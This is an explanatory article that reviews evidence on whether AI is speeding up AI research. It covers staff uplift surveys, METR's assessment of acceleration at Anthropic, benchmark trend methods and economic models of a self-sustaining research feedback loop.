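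None of these shares measures uplift. AI can write all of an engineer's code without saving her any time if instructing the agent and checking its work takes as long as writing the code herself would have. In *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a dataset covering 160,000 developers, AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, but this raised developers' output of code by only 3.6 per cent.

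Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers research as well as code. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no person in the loop). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the two levels that matter most at present. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

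Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. At any one time, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may exaggerate how much changed in six months. If a lot of work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved much of it up to level 4.

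Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calls the index a prototype and based it on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they could share blind spots with the models they rated. The company plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics. Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only AI's share of the work, not how much more work gets done.

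On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The milestone doesn't mean that agents can work alone for days. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, though a human intern would need help too.

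OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This figure counts all the hours that agents ran, including nights spent on dead ends. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

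OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. These changes are some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence because they don't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. They suggest that agents have taken over a real part of the work.

Ramez Naam, a critic of METR's trend, reads OpenAI's data more sceptically. He concludes that the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time has stayed near 15 minutes. OpenAI says that success rates on tasks of several lengths generally rose between January and July. Both can be true, because success on four-hour tasks could rise from 40 to 60 per cent without reaching 80. As researchers come to trust agents, they may also give them harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate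 even as the agents improved. Naam's reading is good evidence that agents still need supervision, but weaker evidence that they aren't helping researchers.

### Why people overestimate their own uplift

When people estimate how much AI helps them, they often count work they would never have done without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median answer for speed was 3, meaning the work would have taken three times as long without AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2.

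A small example shows how people can honestly give either answer. A researcher works 40 hours a week, and AI makes her 1.6 times as fast at her core work. She spends 35 hours on it and does what used to take 56 hours. She spends the other five hours having an agent build an interactive dashboard, which would have taken her 64 hours by hand. The dashboard is only about as useful as eight hours of core work done without AI.

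- **Speed:** without AI, her week's work would have taken 56 + 64 = 120 hours, so she reports an uplift of 120 / 40 = 3.
- **Value:** her week's work is worth 56 + 8 = 64 hours of her old work, so her uplift is 64 / 40 = 1.6.

She isn't wasting her time on the dashboard, since five more hours of core work would also have been worth eight of her old hours. The speed figure is too high because it counts the dashboard as 64 hours of work, the time it would have taken by hand, when she would never have spent that long on it.

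Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

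The respondents also put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3, around the time when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results don't strictly conflict. But the developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Nobody has tested whether people still overestimate by that much, but if they do, a reported uplift of 2 would mean an actual uplift of about 1.4, close to the best estimate from the company study.

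Anthropic's best-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic still expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording.

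Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party run such surveys, and would give most weight to staff who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluding that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also suggests asking managers, who may judge the value of their teams' work more objectively.

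### Estimating uplift from Anthropic's code

Another approach is to estimate the speedup from how much code people produce. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates what the increase would imply for researchers, but stresses that the conclusions are his own and that others at METR disagree.

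Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up anything else. In the simplest economic model, with an elasticity of 1 between code and other work, uplift is:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work:

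| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent | 2.91 |

The uplift stays steady because two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding and have much more time for everything else. To produce eight times as much code in less time, AI must have made them extremely fast at coding. If extra code is very useful, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same output.

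Kwa then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5. AI probably also helps with reading, planning and writing, which would raise the estimate.

The calculation works only if a new line of code is worth about as much as an old one. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the midpoint Kwa uses, output has really risen to 4.4 times the old level and the uplift is about 2. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of this growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025. Researchers may also be producing a lot of code that hardly matters, perhaps because working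 with agents is fun.

The GitHub study gives a stronger reason for caution. Developers in it wrote 8.4 times as many lines with AI, almost the same increase as at Anthropic, but made only 1.65 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases. Putting Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 into Kwa's equations would mean that Anthropic's staff had become about 270 times as fast at coding and now spent less than 2 per cent of their time on it, which isn't believable. The simplest explanation is that lines of code overstate useful output, although the two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing and research at Anthropic may differ from ordinary software development. Kwa's 2.5 is plausible if most of Anthropic's new code is nearly as useful as its old code, but only Anthropic has the data to check that.

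An uplift of 2.5 or more for each researcher would speed up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

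## Has AI progress itself sped up because of AI?

If AI has made researchers two or three times as productive, the models they build should be improving faster than they used to. This is probably happening at Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI caused most of the speedup. The evidence for the faster pace is reasonably good, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence about the cause.

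Faster AI progress is a sign of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. Test scores can show that models are improving faster, but not why. A company whose agents do more of the research should make faster progress, but so should one that hires more people or finds a good training method.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including its list of what METR saw. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on training compute, headcount, merged code and the cost of running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. It worked most closely with two Anthropic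 researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration and who did some of the analysis.

In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies do give it access to their models and credit for using them. Its main findings were:

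| Question | METR's finding |
|---|---|
| How much faster have benchmark scores grown since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much does this depend on the method? | Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| What if the analysis includes all developers' models? | 1.4 times |
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models overall? | About twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise METR |
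| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | About 80 per cent, tentatively |
| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | No |
| How much more productive do staff think they are? | About 12 times on average |

The overall estimate of "about twice" is a judgement that also draws on the redacted evidence. METR's own team had some disagreements about it.

### How to estimate a change of pace

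The benchmark figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To test for a change of pace, an analyst chooses a date, fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the new slope by the old one. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Model finished | Score |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | 113 |
| October 2024 | 126 |
| April 2025 | 133 |
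| October 2025 | 140 |
| April 2026 | 152 |
| October 2026 (unreleased) | 166 |

Scores rose by 14 points in the year to October 2025 and by 26 in the year after it:

26 / 14 = 1.86

Without the unreleased model, the only evidence after October 2025 is a gain of 12 points in six months, or 24 a year:

24 / 14 = 1.71

If the earlier period starts in April 2024, scores rose by 27 points in a year and a half, or 18 a year. The acceleration then looks much smaller, although recent progress is the same:

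26 / 18 = 1.44

Errors in the scores also affect the ratios. If the last score could be off by three points in either direction, the first ratio could be anywhere from 1.64 to 2.07. These calculations use only the first and last model in each period. A real analysis fits a line to all the models, but the same choices affect its result.

Unreleased models made a similar difference at Anthropic. The company's report on its Haiku 5.5 model estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models from 2026, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The last finished training in September or October.

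These internal models also help distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. If Anthropic made one unusually large improvement and then returned to its old pace, a line through the recent scores would still look steeper for a while. The public models alone could suggest that this happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it. Mowshowitz says the single-jump explanation doesn't fit once the chart includes the internal models. The distinction matters for recursion because one lucky discovery would give a company a lead without speeding up its later discoveries.

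The date that separates the two periods can matter even more than the choice of models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview by forecastingaifutures, finds that growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times as fast) if the faster period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times) if it begins with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the larger figure depends on a very short period and is probably weak evidence about the longer trend.

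METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which assumes that one method is correct. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Infobae also reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. Still, the whole range is above 1, and the central estimate is far above 1. Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster, although the estimate of "twice as fast" could easily be off by half.

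### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. Compute could still have contributed to progress without causing it to speed up. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year, and each tripling adds 7 points to its models' scores. Compute then adds 7 points every year, so it can't explain why total growth rose from 14 points a year to 26 unless the company began increasing its compute more quickly.

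Experiment compute is a separate input that METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover. A company with more chips for experiments can test more ideas whether or not agents run the experiments, so the record number of experiments per researcher that OpenAI reported for August can't be credited to agents alone.

METR's estimate of 80 per cent is for the acceleration as of October 2026, not for the whole year. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The timing supports this, because the pace began to rise in late 2025 but Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development as late as February 2026. AI could still have had more than a small effect at first, since it can speed up work that a person leads. Staff told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, with some signs that work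 it does entirely by itself will soon matter more.

A simple calculation shows what METR's estimate implies about researchers. Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate is 0.9 above it. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the earlier rate, and AI makes progress 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with compute unchanged, the uplift for researchers would be:

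1.61^(1/0.55) = 2.4

This is close to the 2.5 that Kwa calculated from the amount of code Anthropic merges. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two estimates use different data (test scores and lines of code). But both depend on rough assumptions about how labour turns into progress, and Kwa's estimate covers an earlier period.

The staff polls give a much higher number. People using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR regards these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

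Redwood Research interprets such numbers strictly. If AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should be equally happy with no AI and staff who do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. At 12 times, they would have to do more than a week's work in a four-hour morning. By Greenblatt's rule, research would then be 12^0.55 = 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. The staff are probably overestimating their uplift, as people often do when they count work they wouldn't have done without AI. The rule could also be wrong about how much extra labour helps.

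A more serious problem is that AECI measures tasks that are easy to check. Models may be improving faster on those tasks than on the rest of what people want from them, which is why METR limits its judgement to "well-specified tasks". This also makes it harder to attribute the faster rise in scores to AI. If Anthropic got better at training models on problems with checkable answers, their scores would rise faster even if agents had done none of the research.

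In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability. It fitted several kinds of curve to each, including a straight line, a line with a bend and an exponential, and compared them using a statistical criterion that penalises unjustified complexity. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People at AI companies developed these models when AI could do very little research, so a new training method can speed up progress without a feedback loop. METR's "other causes" may include another such method.

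METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. However, it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding is best read as METR not finding a bottleneck in 11 weeks, which is weaker than evidence that there isn't one.

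### What the redactions leave uncertain

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say by how much. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

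He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thinks publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is reasonable, because the best evidence that a method speeds up research could well be a description of the method. But it also means the public has to trust METR most where the evidence is hardest to interpret. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what much of the redacted evidence meant.

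Anthropic had a financial interest in the result too. It was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors may like a company whose progress is accelerating. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and a finding like this one could lead to tighter regulation. It isn't obvious which result would have suited the company best.

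Some of METR's credibility comes from its staff having changed their minds after seeing the data, rather than finding what they were looking for. According to Mowshowitz, they hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic's public statements lag behind what the company knows. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed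 the company's early warning threshold in July.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". To help show whether AI caused any speedup, the analysis would need to include how fast experiment compute and headcount grew before and after October 2025. Another company document that reported only a ratio of slopes would not reduce the main uncertainty.

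### Have discoveries sped up in public?

Progress on public benchmarks looks steadier. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, with no obvious change of pace in late 2025.

The rate at which people and AI make discoveries is another source of evidence. If AI had greatly sped up algorithm research in general, public speed records for well-known programs should be falling faster. In August 2026, Cunningham and Rush used agents to collect and analyse all the data they could find for METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), looking for a change around January 2026. They warn that some mistakes probably remain.

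The change is clearest in computer security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft disclosed 1,243 vulnerabilities in 2025 and was on course for about 2.5 times as many in 2026, though it credited AI for very few of them. The number of important discoveries may not be growing as fast as the total. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45 per cent over the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited grew by only 10 per cent. Attackers may not have caught up yet, since they often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

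Mathematics has probably sped up too, but the speedup is harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, compared with 377 in January. A count of papers includes trivial results, so Cunningham and Rush also checked existing lists of open problems. AI helped solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which it helped disprove. They consider this weak evidence of acceleration, because people solve such problems too rarely to establish a normal rate.

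The third area is closest to AI research. Cunningham and Rush tracked seven long-running efforts to make algorithms better, and none showed a clear change of pace:

| Effort | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training a small language model quickly (nanoGPT) | Five improvements credited to AI, with a fairly small share of the total gain |
| Training an image classifier quickly (CIFAR-10) | AI cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, which isn't exceptional by past standards |
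| Compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi, commercial optimisation software | Gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent in the four annual releases from 2022 to 2025 |
| A public library of hard optimisation problems | New solutions still arrive, but at no faster a rate |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year, with none credited to AI |
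| The theoretical cost of multiplying large matrices | Tiny improvements since 2010, all by people |

Gurobi's 2026 release could still change its trend. NanoGPT is also ambiguous, because progress on it almost stopped between January and August 2025 but has been regular since September 2025, which might reflect AI help that the contributors didn't mention. The overall result is still surprising. In January 2026, a research team used a simple model and very little computing to improve the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. If improvements are that easy to find, more of these records should be falling.

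Cunningham and Rush suggest several explanations. People may spend much more on some problems than on others, and Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million in model credit for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Some fields may suit AI better, or have better data. AI companies may also be keeping their discoveries secret, and they have a strong reason to do so with training methods. Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building leading language models.

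Secrecy can't explain the whole pattern, because an AI company has no obvious reason to hide a better chess program. Low spending is a more likely explanation for chess and compression. Some of the older problems may also have few easy gains left. In that case, slow progress on them is weak evidence about research into language models, a younger field where large gains have been common.

Even when AI improves an important algorithm, the effect on AI progress can be small. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, made one of the main calculations in training the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, but this cut total training time by only 1 per cent.

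### How both pictures could be true

Progress at Anthropic could have sped up even though the public index kept rising at a steady rate. Epoch's trend follows the best public models from any developer, so one company can speed up for a long time without affecting it. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 150 and improves by 15 points a year, while a second company starts at 140 and improves by 26. The second company would need about 11 months to catch up, and until then the best score would still rise by 15 points a year. METR's figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included all developers' models, which fits this explanation.

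Industry totals can also overstate acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- or fourfold, became a bigger part of the total.

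Unreleased models account for some of the difference between the indexes, because Epoch can't score a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. If companies are waiting longer to release their best models, public scores will understate recent progress.

The indexes also contain different tests. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and to tasks that agents carry out, while Epoch's gives more weight to mathematics. Anthropic has concentrated much of its effort on coding, so its models could be improving twice as fast on AECI but more slowly on a broader set of tasks. METR's figure would then overstate the general acceleration.

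If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders will be able to separate these explanations by fitting a line to Anthropic's models alone, using Epoch's tests. If that line also steepens after October 2025, the earlier difference came mostly from hidden models and other companies' lead. If it doesn't, the choice of tests is the more likely explanation, and the case that AI has doubled the pace of progress would be considerably weaker.

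## When would the feedback loop sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, progress might not keep accelerating without ever more people and chips. The feedback loop would sustain itself only if each gain in AI sped up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. Current estimates suggest that the loop isn't strong enough yet, but the data are so poor that it could be close to that threshold. The main objection to the idea that it could sustain itself is that research also needs chips for experiments, and extra AI labour may not make up for a shortage of them.

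Good did not examine this question and instead assumed that better designers would keep finding large improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its new intelligence to improve itself. Economists have since adapted a standard model of innovation to answer the question.

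### A model of the loop

Software efficiency is how much AI work a company can do with its chips. If it doubles, the company can run twice as many AI systems doing research on the same hardware. More research effort makes efficiency grow faster, but past progress slows that growth because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

In symbols, let A be software efficiency, E research effort and g the growth rate of A:

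g = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the units. λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate, but λ may be lower because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles if effort stays constant.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls systems that could do this ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". When efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, which means that E grows in proportion to A:

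g ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

Take λ = 1. If r is 1.2, β is 0.83, and the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.17 = 1.12 with each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling then takes 0.89 of the time of the last. If r is 0.7, β is 1.43, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the totals are:

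| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Five doublings (32 times) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |

Progress would accelerate only gradually at first after crossing the threshold. The first five doublings take four years at r = 1.2 and five years at r = 1, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy benchmark scores.

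Taken literally, r = 1.2 also means that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. The 13th would take three months and the 25th about three weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, because the time each cycle of the loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took three months, each generation could still bring more doublings than the last. Growth would then be faster than exponential, but efficiency would not become infinite in a finite time.

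*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. It focuses on a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI makes progress accelerate even if staff, chips and other outside inputs don't grow. This acceleration can also be temporary, since r may fall as the best ideas run out.

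### Why diminishing returns don't settle the question

Sceptics often argue that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that research productivity had fallen across industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress took more and more research effort. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis of AI by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find too.

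This is good evidence that β is above zero, but the loop can sustain itself as long as β is below λ. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, but also doubles the number of AI researchers, each doubling will take only 0.9 times as long as the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same general point, that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. Most industries have no equivalent of the extra researchers; a better variety of wheat, for example, doesn't increase the number of plant breeders.

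Diminishing returns to running many agents at once are a bigger problem for the theory. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents make a group faster but do much less to help it solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, whereas models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. If doubling the number of agents increases useful research effort by only a fifth, λ is 0.26 and, with β still at 0.83, r falls from 1.2 to 0.32.

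But solving one hard problem is a severe test, because much of AI research consists of separate questions that agents can investigate at the same time. Better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, which a model that only counts copies leaves out. Still, copies of one AI model are likely to have similar ideas and miss the same mistakes, so they probably duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. Estimates of r based on human research may therefore be too high.

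### How partial automation weakens the loop

If people still do part of the research, better software multiplies only the rest. In a simple version of the model, AI has a weight of a in research and people have the remaining weight of 1 − a:

E = (human labour)^(1 − a) × (AI labour)^a

If the number of people stays the same, doubling AI labour raises effort by a factor of 2^a, and the condition for acceleration becomes a × r > 1. AI's weight, a, would have to exceed 0.83 if r is 1.2, but only 0.53 if r is 1.9. The loop can therefore become self-sustaining before AI does everything, but only if r is well above 1.

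That formula lets AI labour partly replace the missing human labour. If every task is essential, Amdahl's law applies instead, and the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI in this situation: AI does more research per unit of compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

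The second effect can keep the loop going. Suppose that research requires its tasks in fixed proportions and that AI does its own tasks almost instantly. If the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by half, the same staff can do twice as much research. If every doubling of software efficiency halved that share, the loop would be as strong as it is under full automation. But if each doubling cut the share by only a tenth, research effort would rise by just 11 per cent, and r would have to be above 6 for growth to accelerate.

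How quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks therefore matters more than how many it does now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Whether automation will advance that quickly depends on the tasks AI is worst at, such as choosing research questions, and there is little evidence on those.

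### Estimates of r

When software efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, because steady growth means the extra effort has exactly offset the rising difficulty. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho examined several methods of estimating r. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that they found it possible that r exceeds 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and differed between kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill later found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite the work of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and a study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, as evidence that software progress would not accelerate if a fixed number of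 human researchers had to produce it all. None of these researchers expects acceleration unless AI adds to research effort.

The estimates above 1 support the idea of a self-sustaining loop, but they are weak evidence because AI companies don't publish how efficient their best training methods are or how much research effort went into them. Outsiders often have to estimate research effort from total headcount, which includes sales and office staff. They also have to infer software progress from published models, and there is little information about the training compute of models released since 2024.

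Even the yearly gain in efficiency is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from a 1.5-fold to a 10-fold gain per year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. If research effort tripled every year, these estimates would imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1.

A deeper problem is that all these estimates come from a period when companies were adding chips as well as researchers. The model depends on the value of r when AI researchers work with a fixed number of chips, a situation nobody has observed.

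### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know exactly how AI contributes to research. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the result is above 1:

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. For r they use 1, on the assumption that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. The middle term then has to be at least:

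1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 per cent.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI was helping engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later put their uplift at about 4. If that is right, the average gain per point was:

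4^(1/16) = 1.09

At 9 per cent per point, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The same model gives a similar gap with less generous assumptions about uplift. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa calculated, and labour counts for only part of research, as in Greenblatt's rule of thumb, then research becomes 2.5^0.55 = 1.66 times as fast. That is about 3 per cent a point, which makes the loop five times too weak. With an uplift of 2, it is more than six times too weak. Staff probably overestimate their own uplift, so Naam's figure is plausible.

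The conclusion depends just as much on r. Keeping the other assumptions the same, the estimates of yearly efficiency gains imply very different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, if research effort triples each year | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42 per cent |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
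| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough to sustain the loop. That combination is unlikely, because 9 per cent is probably too high and research effort has recently been growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make r lower than the table shows. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, the table shows that changing one uncertain number can reverse the conclusion.

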